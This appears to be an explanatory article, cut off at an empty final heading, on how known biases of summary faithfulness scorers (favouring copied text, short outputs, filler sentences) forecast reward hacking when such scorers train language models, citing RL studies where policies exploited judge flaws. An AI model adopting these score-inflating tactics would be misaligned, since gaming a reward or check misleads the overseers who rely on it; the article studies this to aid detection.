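# What the failures of automatic faithfulness scorers for summaries predict about reward hacking

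## Faithfulness scorers and reward models

A faithfulness scorer is a program that rates how well a source text supports a summary of it. These programs multiplied from about 2020, when neural summarizers could paraphrase fluently but often added content that was not in the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reported such content, known as hallucination, in more than 70% of single-sentence news summaries. Checking summaries by hand is slow and expensive, which makes automatic scoring appealing.

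Like a faithfulness scorer, a reward model reads a text and returns a number, but developers use the number for training. A language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the score partly follows a surface feature that is easy to produce, training can produce more of that feature and raise the reward without improving the answers, which is called reward hacking. Researchers who test faithfulness scorers have documented several such features, including copied wording, length and filler. Each documented weakness can help predict what training on a similar scorer will produce.

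### What counts as faithful

A source might be a single sentence: "The city council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge because engineers had found cracks in two of its supports." One summary might copy the opening: "The city council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge." Another might use mostly new words: "Damaged supports have persuaded councillors to shut a local bridge." Both are faithful because the source supports everything in them. The summary "The city council voted on Tuesday to demolish the Mill Street bridge" is unfaithful, although it differs from the copied one by a single word.

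Faithfulness measures a summary against its source, not against the world. A summary that added the year the bridge opened would be unfaithful even if the year were right. Researchers use the term "factuality" for agreement with the world. They divide unfaithful content into intrinsic errors, which distort something in the source (the demolition), and extrinsic errors, which add something the source doesn't contain (the year). Faithfulness and factuality often agree in practice. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were also factually wrong.

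Definitions of faithfulness differ on omissions. *Trust but Verify*, a survey of more than forty studies (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025), defines a faithful summary as one that doesn't add, omit or contradict information. But a scorer that only checks whether the source supports each sentence can't detect omissions, so it would give full marks to a summary that said only "The council voted on Tuesday" if the source supported that sentence.

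### How the scorers work

Entailment scorers use a natural language inference classifier to estimate whether the summary follows from the source. SummaC, for example, compares each summary sentence with each source sentence and then combines the resulting probabilities. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, these scorers can give low scores to legitimate paraphrases, or to sentences that merge several facts, when their training data contained nothing similar.

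Question-answering scorers generate questions from the summary and look for the answers in the source. For the demolition summary, one question might be "What did the council vote to do?" The answer from the summary is "demolish the bridge", the answer from the source is "close the bridge", and the mismatch lowers the score. The method shows where an error is, but it needs a lot of computation, and a poor question or an overly strict comparison of answers can make the score inaccurate.

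Trained checkers are classifiers that learn directly from examples of faithful and unfaithful sentences. FactCC learned from unfaithful examples generated automatically by swapping names or inserting negations, among other edits. DAE judges smaller units, the grammatical links between words, such as the link between a verb and its object. Trained checkers overlap with entailment scorers, and the survey classes both programs as entailment scorers. Their training data matter here because a checker can learn superficial features of its examples instead of learning whether the source supports a sentence. Both programs favoured copied text.

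The newest approach is to give a general-purpose language model the source and the summary and ask it to judge whether the summary is faithful. This approach needs no special training data. Lamsiyah and colleagues list its drawbacks as cost, opaque reasoning, and judgments that can change with the prompt or from one run to the next.

Researchers validate a faithfulness scorer by comparing its scores with human ratings on a fixed collection of summaries. The TRUE benchmark did this for 12 metrics on 11 datasets. Metrics based on entailment and question answering did best, though they were less reliable on long inputs. The human ratings are also noisy. SummEval found no correlation between expert and crowd-worker judgments. Moreover, agreement with humans on a fixed collection covers only the kinds of summaries in that collection. If most copied sentences in it are faithful, a scorer's ratings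 can correlate well with human ratings because it rewards copying. Copying is then a spurious correlate, a surface feature that tracks human judgment on one set of texts but may not do so on another.

### Measuring how much a summary copies

The usual measures of copying come from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, which introduced a dataset of 1.3 million news articles with summaries. Their procedure reads the summary from left to right. At each position it looks for the longest run of words that also occurs in the article, marks that run as a copied fragment, and continues after it. A single shared word counts as a fragment of length one. With |S| for the number of words in the summary and |f| for the number of words in a fragment, the two measures are:

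coverage = (1 / |S|) × the sum of |f| over all fragments

density = (1 / |S|) × the sum of |f|² over all fragments

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in fragments copied from the article. Density is the average, over all the summary's words, of the length of the copied fragment each word belongs to, with new words counted as zero. A 10-word summary with copied fragments of 6 and 2 words has a coverage of 8/10 = 0.8 and a density of (6 × 6 + 2 × 2)/10 = 4. Density distinguishes copied passages from shared vocabulary. If the same eight words occurred in the article but never next to each other in that order, coverage would still be 0.8, but density would fall to 0.8.

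In the bridge example, the copied summary has a coverage of 1 and a density of 12. The paraphrase shares only "supports", "to" and "bridge" with the source, so it scores 0.3 on both. The false summary matches the source in fragments of 7 and 4 words on either side of "demolish", which gives it a coverage of 0.92 and a density of 5.4. A scorer that relied on either measure would rate the false summary far above the faithful paraphrase.

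### From preferences to a trained model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method of that name (RLHF), sets out the standard recipe. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then take a language model, add a small layer that turns its internal state into a single score r, and train it on these pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, converts scores into a predicted preference:

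P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being chosen, and a lead of 2 points raises that to about 88%. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice. It is about 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 points and about 2.13 if it trails by 2. Only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The formula doesn't include the annotators' reasons, so if the longer answer wins most of the pairs, giving longer answers higher scores lowers the loss, even if the annotators chose them for something other than length.

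The language model in training is called the policy. It samples answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities toward the answers that scored well. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to estimate what score to expect. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, does without that network. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives every answer an advantage:

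advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. When all answers in a group score the same, it gets no training signal from them. When only one answer earns a reward, that answer gets a large positive advantage.

Most RLHF recipes also subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is a coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference copy, usually the model it started from. For a single answer, the divergence term is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. If training makes an answer a thousand times more likely, the penalty lowers its reward by about 6.9 times the coefficient. *Learning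 a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes the penalty as the prevalent guard against reward hacking in PPO training. It can fail because it limits how far the policy moves regardless of whether the move is an improvement.

Best-of-n selection applies the same pressure without reinforcement learning. The model generates n answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. (If developers then fine-tune the model on the answers they kept, the method is called rejection sampling.) The selected answer is always one the model could already write. If 1% of the model's answers contain a trick that exploits a flaw in the scorer, the chance that at least one sample contains it is about 4% with 4 samples and about 47% with 64. A larger n therefore makes the flaw more likely to affect which answer is kept.

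### Gehrmann's case that the two are one tool

Sebastian Gehrmann's position paper *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (October 2025) compares reward models with evaluation metrics, which include faithfulness scorers. It argues that both estimate the quality of generated text, try to match human judgment, and suffer from spurious correlations. On this view, they are the same tool, used by two research communities that rarely read each other's work.

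The history supports much of this. Years before RLHF was applied to language models, researchers trained translation and summarization systems directly on metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count words shared with a human-written reference. The systems learned to write clumsy text that scored well. Researchers responded by combining the reward with ordinary language-model training, and later switched to metrics that compare meanings. When RLHF was applied to summarization in 2020, its developers compared ROUGE with their preference data but, Gehrmann notes, left out the newer metrics. The 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, cited none of the earlier work on reinforcement learning for text generation.

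To measure the separation between reward-model and metrics research, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers and examined about 10,000 of their citations for each field and year from 2021 to 2025. Less than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. Almost 40% of citations in reward-model papers were to other work on rewards and reinforcement learning, while about 15 to 20% of those in metrics papers were to other metrics work. Reward-model papers also cited more recent work, with 62.2% of their citations going to work less than two years old, compared with 46.8% for metrics papers. Gehrmann assigned papers to fields by keywords in titles and abstracts and warns against reading much into the exact figures.

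Two small experiments accompany the count. In one, Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard translation questions from RewardBench-M, a multilingual benchmark for reward models. For each question, the model must pick which of two translations human raters scored higher. The table compares CometKiwi's accuracy, in percent, with that of the two best models from the benchmark's own evaluation.

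| Direction | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71 | 62 | 59 |
| English to German | 61 | 69 | 68 |
| Chinese to English | 77 | 76 | 59 |
| English to Chinese | 80 | 79 | 86 |

CometKiwi wins outright only on English-to-Chinese translation, nearly ties for the lead on English-to-German, and clearly loses on translation from either language into English. That is still respectable for a small, old program that the benchmark's creators had not thought to include. The result supports the charge that metrics have been neglected more than it supports any claim that they are superior.

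The other experiment tested faithfulness directly and had the opposite result. SEAHORSE is a collection of over 100,000 human judgments of summaries in several languages. Gehrmann gave language models the human annotators' instructions and asked whether each of 7,793 summaries was attributable to its article. A model fine-tuned on SEAHORSE's training data reached a correlation of 0.59 with the human labels, compared with 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.47 for GPT-5. The fine-tuned model had the advantage of learning from the same annotators, and Gehrmann allows that quirks in the annotation could explain part of the gap. The agreement between the two reasoning models may matter more for reward hacking. They agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, while human raters agreed on 73%. Gehrmann infers that the models respond to similar features of the text. If so, one of them would be a weak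 check on a policy trained against the other.

Gehrmann wants research on metrics and research on reward models to share methods but stay separate, because the tools are not interchangeable. Metrics usually measure one narrow quality, whereas a reward model has to score many tasks at once. Its developers may also want it to reflect whether an answer refuses a harmful request or follows a company's policy, and such a model may be of little use outside the organization that built it. Developers typically train and test reward models on pairs of answers, while metrics tend to give scores on a continuous scale. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, so a metric that is also used as the reward can no longer serve as an independent check.

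The paper makes it plausible that flaws in faithfulness scorers carry over to reward models. But it includes no policy training, so other experiments are needed to determine whether training exploits those flaws.

### When a scorer failure counts as a forecast

A scorer failure found on fixed texts predicts an exploit if a policy trained on that kind of scorer shifts its outputs in the direction the failure rewards, and held-out evaluators (scorers or human panels not used in the training) find no matching gain. Both conditions are necessary. The shift alone is not enough because a summarizer that copies more after training may have become more faithful, in which case the higher score was correct.

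Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition with the same structure. They treat a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and define reward hacking as training that raises average bias while average true quality stays flat or falls. Nobody can observe true quality outside a laboratory, so the choice of held-out evaluator matters a great deal. Many experiments use a "gold" reward model, a larger model that stands in for human judgment. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the typical result: the score used in training keeps rising, while the gold score improves for a time and then often declines. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead used a panel of three frontier models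 from different families, to depend less on any single evaluator. Human evaluation is also imperfect. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that when human approval supplies both the training signal and the test, the errors in the two will coincide. The most convincing evaluator differs in kind from the reward, such as annotators who check each claim against the source.

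The study by Wang and colleagues contains both hits and false alarms for the forecast that a policy will exploit a known bias in its judge. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a fixed format, and then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on instruction following or health questions. Six of the eight settings were hits, in which the policy adopted the feature while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. With the self-praise bonus on health questions, the trained policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench, against 47.4 for a policy trained without the bonus. The other two settings (blessings in instruction following and format in health answers) were false alarms, in which the policy did not adopt the feature despite the bonus.

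A miss is an exploit that no study of the scorer had foreseen. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) retrained a reward model on examples of the exploits found in an earlier run, then trained a policy on the corrected version. Scores on a separate benchmark rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The new exploits were mostly different from the old ones, so even an accurate list of known flaws is incomplete.

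### Why a correlation is not enough

Measurements on fixed texts predict the outcome of training poorly, even for overall quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy on preference pairs and the performance of the policy trained on it. Kim, Kang and colleagues report the same weakness for existing benchmarks in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models with benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5. The policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score.

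The fixed texts leave out the policy. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the policy writes, so a flaw matters if the policy can produce the feature that is wrongly rewarded and if doing so is an easier way to get reward than improving. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* with a small mathematics model trained by GRPO, where the only reward was a language-model judge's verdict on whether an answer matched the reference. Some judges accept nonsense, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers measured how often the policy produced it before training and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. They call the product of these two rates "exposure". With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that makes up 4% of answers and passes 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step, while one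 that makes up 0.3% of answers and passes 90% of the time earns fewer than one.

In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy ended up exploiting the judge, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure appeared first. The judge's error rate alone correctly predicted that pattern in 6 of these runs, and the policy's prior tendencies alone did so in 2. The untouched policy produced such patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers had to plant them in its fine-tuning data. Three control runs without planting showed no exploitation, even though they used the most vulnerable judge and an audit of that judge alone would have flagged a risk.

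Lyu and colleagues found more exploitation on hard problems than on easy ones. They compared 12 pairs of runs that matched except for the set of problems, and exploitation occurred only on the hard problems in 7 pairs and only on the easy ones in none. On hard problems the vulnerable judges at first accepted about a fifth of all answers, so an accepted trick scored well above its group's average and received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted nearly two thirds, mostly honest solutions, and the same trick received 0.7 to 0.8. The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different collections, and the study used only one policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, and artificially planted tricks. But the GRPO formula gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are accepted, and there is no obvious reason for this effect to be limited to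 mathematics.

In Wang and colleagues' instruction-following runs, the policy took up a bias earlier when the favored feature already tended to accompany good answers. The preferred words, which appeared slightly more often with success than with failure, took hold around step 116, while self-praise, which appeared more often with failure, took hold around step 478. Copying in summaries meets all the conditions that these results suggest make a bias easy to learn, since the source is in the prompt, copying it takes no understanding, and a copied sentence is usually faithful. It is harder to predict whether a summarizer would learn to add filler. A stock sentence is easy to write, but if the summarizer almost never writes one, training has no examples to reward, and a scorer's tendency to overrate filler may have no effect.

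## Scorers that favoured copied text: FactCC and DAE

FactCC and DAE, two trained checkers from 2019 and 2020, give higher scores to summaries that copy more from the source. Their developers had few human judgments to use as training data, so they generated most training examples automatically. Both methods treated text copied unchanged from the source as correct.

### Training on edited sentences and word links

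Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built FactCC's training set from CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with summaries. They drew random sentences from the articles and kept them as correct examples. To get reworded correct examples, they machine-translated the sentences into another language and back. They then made incorrect examples from these sentences by replacing a name or number with another from the same article, swapping a pronoun, or adding or removing a negation. They also duplicated or deleted random words to make the checker robust to clumsy output. This gave them about a million examples, half of them correct. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on these examples to classify a sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the whole article.

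On 503 sentences from real summarizers, FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74% (the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect sentences). The same BERT model trained on ordinary entailment data reached 52%, barely above chance. But in FactCC's training set, an unbroken run of words copied from the article was a strong sign of a correct example, and FactCC could have learned to rely on it. For example, an edit that replaces "Mill Street" with another street from the article hardly changes coverage, because every word of the sentence still occurs in the source, but it lowers density by breaking one long copied run into two shorter ones.

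DAE (dependency arc entailment) judges the grammatical links between words, which a parser identifies. In "engineers found cracks", one link marks "engineers" as the subject of "found" and another marks "cracks" as its object. DAE estimates whether the source supports each link, then averages the estimates to score the sentence. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, trained it on paraphrases. They labelled every link in a reference paraphrase as supported. They also had a model write ten paraphrases of each sentence and used the ones it ranked lowest, which were the most likely to contain errors. In these, they labelled a link as supported if it also occurred in the original sentence or the reference paraphrase. Of the remaining links, they left unlabelled any that also appeared in the model's top-ranked paraphrase and labelled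 the rest as unsupported.

Under these rules, a link that also occurs in the source is never a negative example, even though it can be wrong in its new context. When Goyal and Durrett labelled 100 sentence pairs by hand, they agreed with the automatic labels 82% of the time, and most of the links wrongly marked as supported were exact matches with the source. They also noticed that the trained checker was biased toward accepting links shared with the input.

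DAE learned to do more than match links against the source. On held-out links it was right 88% of the time, compared with 74% for a rule that accepts a link only if the source contains it. On a standard test of 373 article sentences, each paired with a correct and an incorrect summary sentence, DAE scored the correct one higher in 83.6% of cases, almost the same as humans (83.9%). But counting the share of links that also occur in the source gave 74.8%, which beat both a BERT entailment model (72.3%) and a question-answering scorer (72.1%). Because plain overlap does this well, the test is weak evidence of whether a scorer relies on overlap.

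Checkers can do much worse on summaries that copy little from the source. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained several checkers, including DAE, on automatically generated errors. The checkers were over 90% accurate on new errors generated the same way. On real CNN/DailyMail summaries, which copy heavily, most of them scored between 71% and 77%. On XSum, a dataset of one-sentence BBC summaries with little copying, they scored between 51% and 54%, where chance is 50%.

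The errors in the two datasets also differ. Only 14% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries contained errors, mostly from shortening or merging source sentences. On XSum, 60% of the errors made by BART, a widely used summarizer, were content with no basis in the article. Training DAE on 2,000 human-annotated XSum examples raised its accuracy on XSum to 79%, but the best checker trained this way reached only 56% on CNN/DailyMail. Human labels therefore helped a lot, but only for the kind of summary the annotators had seen.

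### Agreement with people and with density

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, examined how far copying could account for the scorers' agreement with human ratings. Their definition assumes a carefully constructed test set on which a spurious correlate, such as copying, no longer tracks human judgment. A scorer is spuriously correlated with such a feature if it meets two conditions:

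1. Its scores agree closely with human judgment on the evaluation texts but not on the test set.
2. Its scores still correlate with the feature on the test set.

Their example is a dialogue benchmark in which every reply is either professional writing or ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would do extremely well on it, although it measures nothing about the conversation.

For CNN/DailyMail summaries from 16 systems, FactCC's scores had a rank correlation of 0.36 with human faithfulness ratings and 0.59 with density, a measure of copying. For DAE, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Both scorers therefore correlated more strongly with copying than with the human ratings they were supposed to predict. Density alone agreed with the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC.

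These correlations don't prove that the scorers rely on copying, because copied summaries in this collection tend to be faithful, and even an accurate scorer would correlate somewhat with density. Durmus and colleagues therefore tested the scorers on systems for which copying is a poor guide to faithfulness. They first measured how often each scorer ranked two of the 16 systems in the same order as the human ratings. Then they repeated the comparison within an "abstractive faithful" group, whose systems had a human rating above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30. Most of the best summarizers of the time were in this group.

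| Scorer | Correct, all pairs (%) | Correct, abstractive faithful pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DAE | 80.39 | 37.88 |
| FactCC | 78.87 | 38.26 |
| Density | 81.01 | 40.45 |
| Coverage | 56.54 | 26.60 |

Across all pairs, neither trained scorer beat density. Within the abstractive faithful group, both were less than 50% accurate. Durmus and colleagues attribute the drop to these systems copying to a similar degree, so that density no longer separates them. That explains why accuracy falls toward 50%, where a scorer with no useful information would stay, but a scorer has to be wrong in a consistent direction to fall below it. The scorers may have favoured copying, since the system with the higher density had the lower human rating in about 60% of these pairs. That pattern could arise if the newest summarizers reworded more and also made fewer errors. A scorer that follows density would then rate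 the worse system higher in most pairs.

The group is a subset of only 16 systems, so a few pairs can change the percentages considerably. The paper reports the scorers' correlations with density for the whole collection, not within the group, so it supports the second condition only indirectly. The pairs can still be ranked, since a checker that Durmus and colleagues trained to ignore density did better than chance on them.

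The same pattern appeared in dialogue with USL-H and an entailment model trained on altered evidence, two learned scorers tested on replies that are supposed to be based on a Wikipedia passage. Their scores had correlations of 0.30 and 0.37 with human judgments of support, but both had a correlation of about 0.51 with density. The preference for copied text is therefore not limited to news summaries or to the way FactCC and DAE were trained.

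The low accuracy within the abstractive faithful group is the more serious problem for a developer. A developer using DAE to choose between two summarizers in this group would have picked the less faithful one about six times in ten. Reinforcement learning involves many similar choices, but they are between individual answers to one prompt, so the error rate may differ.

### Word overlap in entailment models

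Entailment models had a similar weakness before researchers built faithfulness scorers from them. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen wrote sentence pairs that share their words but differ in meaning, like "The council sued the engineers" and "The engineers sued the council". Models trained on MNLI, a standard entailment dataset, tended to label such pairs as entailed. High word overlap usually goes with entailment in MNLI, so a model can get most examples right without working out who did what to whom.

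Sentence-level entailment models make the same mistake on summaries. In examples from Goyal and Durrett's 2020 experiments, a model trained on MNLI gave high scores to sentences whose words resembled the source but which joined a verb to the wrong subject or object. DAE caught these errors because it checks the link between the words. However, every link found in the source was labelled as correct in its training data, which brought the problem back in another form.

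Neither FactCC nor DAE was trained on MNLI, so their bias towards copied text can't have come directly from that dataset. More likely, each learned it from its own training examples, where overlap with the source was easy to detect and usually predicted the automatic label. Human preference data could have the same effect on a reward model if annotators usually chose the answer that stayed closest to the source.

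### Is copied text simply safer?

One could argue that rewarding copying, as these scorers do, may be justified, because a summarizer that repeats the source has fewer chances to add unsupported claims.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) provide good evidence in *Faithful or Extractive?* that copying alone can make a summarizer considerably more faithful. They divided a summarizer's training examples into four groups, from least to most copied, and fine-tuned a copy of BART on each group. None of the four models was specifically trained to be faithful. Three annotators judged each model's summaries of 200 articles. On Gigaword, a dataset of news headlines, the model trained on the least copied examples had a coverage of 50% and a faithfulness rating of 72%, while the model trained on the most copied examples had a coverage of 87% and a rating of 89%.

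Plotting the four models' coverage against their faithfulness gives a baseline curve, which shows how faithful a summarizer can be at each level of copying without any special technique. Ladhak and colleagues credit a method with a real improvement, which they call "effective faithfulness", only if it lies above this curve. They tested an ordinary BART model trained on all the data and two published methods for making summaries more faithful. One of these, loss truncation, drops training examples that the model predicts very poorly. The other uses DAE to find unsupported words in the training summaries and ignores them. The last column below gives the curve's faithfulness at the same coverage, estimated by drawing straight lines between the four models.

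| Gigaword summarizer | Coverage (%) | Faithfulness rating (%) | Curve at same coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Training filtered by DAE | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 |

Both published methods beat ordinary BART, but neither reached the curve. On Wikihow, a collection of how-to articles, DAE filtering rose above the curve but loss truncation did not. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from extra copying. The Gigaword figures don't quite establish that, because DAE filtering raised coverage by 2 points and faithfulness by 3, while the curve rises by only about 0.4 points for the same increase in coverage. The figures do show that a developer could have done at least as well by training on examples with more copying.

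The selector in the last row is Ladhak and colleagues' own method. It takes one summary from each of the four models and keeps the least copied one that FactCC, further trained on their human annotations, accepts as faithful. This system copied less than ordinary BART and was slightly more faithful. When human judgments replaced FactCC, the selected summaries were 98% faithful with a coverage of only 64%. So for nearly every article, at least one of the four models had written a faithful summary, often without heavy copying. A scorer that could recognize those summaries could select them without favouring copied text.

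Summaries made of copied text can also make claims that the source doesn't support. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, examined 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had assembled entirely from pieces of CNN/DailyMail articles. One article reports that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest, that they leave thousands of pounds of trash behind, and that an Indian army team therefore plans to collect some of it. One summary omits the statement about trash, so the words "That's why" tie the clean-up to the climbers' failure to reach the top. Another joins a fragment about the deaths of more than 200 climbers to a fragment about cleaning up trash, so that they seem to have died doing it.

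Annotators found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries, but Zhang and colleagues define unfaithfulness broadly. The most common problems were references with no clear target (15.4%) and passages that lacked the context they needed (10.7%). Another 4.9% were misleading in some other way. One summary of a steak-eating contest, for example, described the football players and wrestlers but left out the woman who beat them, so a reader might think the men had won. Only the other two kinds of error produced claims that the source does not support: references that point to the wrong thing (3.9%) and false connections between passages (1.1%). Counting only these errors, at most about 5% of the summaries were unfaithful. Earlier studies that Zhang and colleagues cite found unfaithful content in about 30% and 42% of CNN/DailyMail summaries written in new words.

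The defender is therefore largely right about averages, but FactCC and DAE were little use for finding the exceptions. FactCC gave 15 of the 16 copying systems an average score of at least 0.90 out of 1, and DAE reported error rates of 2% or less for all of them. Their results correlated only weakly with the total number of problems, at 0.11 and 0.05 respectively. FactCC did give its lowest average, 0.77, to the system with the most problems, the one that spliced together parts of sentences. It had some success with false connections (a correlation of 0.24) but none with wrong references. DAE had almost no success with either. Both checkers judge individual sentences or links, but these errors arise between sentences or fragments.

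As a result, the scorers could help distinguish a careless paraphraser from a cautious copier, but they were poor at comparing two good paraphrasers or two copiers. Training can shift a summarizer from careless paraphrasing to copying. At first, the extra copying may remove real errors, which would justify the higher score. Once most of the text is copied, the score provides little information about the errors that remain.

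### Shorter summaries and higher scores

Neither checker can detect omissions, a limitation that Goyal and Durrett acknowledge for DAE, so a summary loses nothing by leaving content out.

A scorer that fails a whole summary for one error, as the 2021 version of DAE does, fails longer summaries more often even when every sentence is equally reliable. If each sentence has an independent 95% chance of passing, a five-sentence summary passes 77% of the time and a ten-sentence summary 60%. A scorer that averages over sentences doesn't have this problem, but it still favours short summaries if later sentences tend to be worse.

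Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, found such a decline in long summaries of hospital records and of chemistry and biomedical papers. Their faithfulness measure, which combined three automatic scorers, correlated at −0.75 with summary length. One of the scorers, applied sentence by sentence, rose slightly up to the third sentence and then fell. Adams and colleagues attribute the decline to generated text getting worse as it gets longer. However, the length analysis used no human judgements, and all three scorers also correlated with density, so some of the decline could come from later sentences copying less. Whatever the cause, stopping early would raise the reward of a policy trained on such a scorer.

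Adams and colleagues also tried 14 ways of choosing candidate summaries for an extra round of training meant to make summaries more relevant. Choosing the shortest candidates produced the largest average gain in the faithfulness score, about a tenth of a standard deviation, while choosing the longest produced almost none. In a separate test, chemists compared abstracts of 25 papers. A model tuned for faithfulness made 1.9 errors per abstract, compared with 3.2 before tuning, but the chemists ranked its abstracts slightly lower for relevance. In the one set of abstracts that the paper prints, the version tuned for faithfulness is also clearly the shortest. This is weak evidence because it is only one set, but it shows how a summarizer could make fewer errors partly by saying less.

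Dialogue scorers relate to length differently. Durmus and colleagues tested three learned scorers of reply quality on three datasets and compared them with length and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. On TopicalChat, a dataset of conversations about eight broad topics, a simple combination of length and perplexity agreed with human ratings better than any of the three scorers. Longer replies tended to score higher in six of the nine pairings of scorer and dataset. The scorer USL-H had a correlation with length of 0.51 on one dataset and −0.21 on another, so length can distort a scorer in either direction. The case for shorter text applies to scorers that measure only support, because they give no credit for useful content.

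### Two forecasts for training

The first prediction is that a policy trained on a scorer like FactCC or DAE will copy more. Its coverage and density should rise during training, and its score should rise with them. Human ratings of faithfulness may well rise too, since the first additional copying is likely to remove some real errors. A fair test must therefore compare the policy with an ordinary summarizer that copies as much, as Ladhak and colleagues did. The prediction of reward hacking is correct if the policy is no more faithful than that summarizer, or if it keeps copying more after human ratings stop improving.

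The second forecast is that the policy's summaries should become shorter and leave out more of the source's important content, while the share of supported statements stays the same or rises. Checking each statement against the source would miss this loss, so the held-out evaluator also has to measure how much important content the summary includes. This forecast is less certain than the first because it rests on how the scorers work and on automatic measurements, and it assumes that the policy has no easier way to raise its average, such as adding stock phrases that a checker accepts. A minimum length or a second reward for useful content could also prevent this change, whereas a policy can copy more at any length.

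## Filler sentences that raise the score

Another easy way to raise an average score is to add sentences that contain no information. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, measured how much this filler raises scores on six scorers. QuestEval is a question-answering scorer, and SummaC-Conv is an entailment scorer. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are trained checkers, newer than FactCC and DAE. UniEval uses a fine-tuned language model to answer a yes-or-no question about faithfulness. AlignScore splits a summary into parts, scores each part against the source and combines the results. MiniCheck is a language model fine-tuned on synthetic examples. The sixth scorer, ChatGPT-DA, prompts GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, to rate how consistent a summary is with its source.

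### Easy summaries and hard ones

Before testing filler, Ramprasad and Wallace checked how much of the scorers' success surface features could explain. They trained a small neural network to predict human faithfulness labels from features such as the word pairs and names a summary shares with its source, its proportion of new words, and how much shorter it is than the source. They trained the network on news summaries, mostly by older systems, and tested it mainly on texts by recent language models, including summaries of dialogues, Reddit posts and clinical visits.

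They then labeled each test summary easy if the network was right and confident, hard if it was wrong and confident, and medium otherwise. A hard summary is therefore one whose surface features are misleading, like the false summary that copies everything about the Mill Street bridge except the word "demolish".

All six scorers did best on the easy summaries. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv did much worse on the others. UniEval, MiniCheck and ChatGPT-DA declined less, but they also did poorly on the hard group. Part of that drop may come from bad labels, because mislabelled summaries are likely to end up in the hard group.

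### Real corrections and harmless edits

A good scorer should raise a summary's score when someone corrects its errors and leave it unchanged when someone only rewords the summary. Ramprasad and Wallace took their corrections from GenAudit, a dataset that pairs unfaithful summaries with minimally edited, faithful versions. To produce harmless edits, they had a GPT-4 model rewrite summaries in eight ways, including paraphrasing, shortening, reordering the sentences and adding an irrelevant sentence from the source. They checked only some of the rewrites by hand, so a few may contain new errors.

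QuestEval and SummaC-Conv did not score the corrected summaries meaningfully higher. Most scorers did give a higher score when an irrelevant sentence from the source was added, often raising it by at least as much as for a real correction. The added sentence is faithful, but it leaves the original error in place. MiniCheck and UniEval also lowered their scores when a summary was reworded with a negation that kept its meaning, such as "did not realize" for "mistakenly believed". Only ChatGPT-DA consistently raised its scores for corrections and kept them fairly steady under harmless edits.

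### Two phrases with no content

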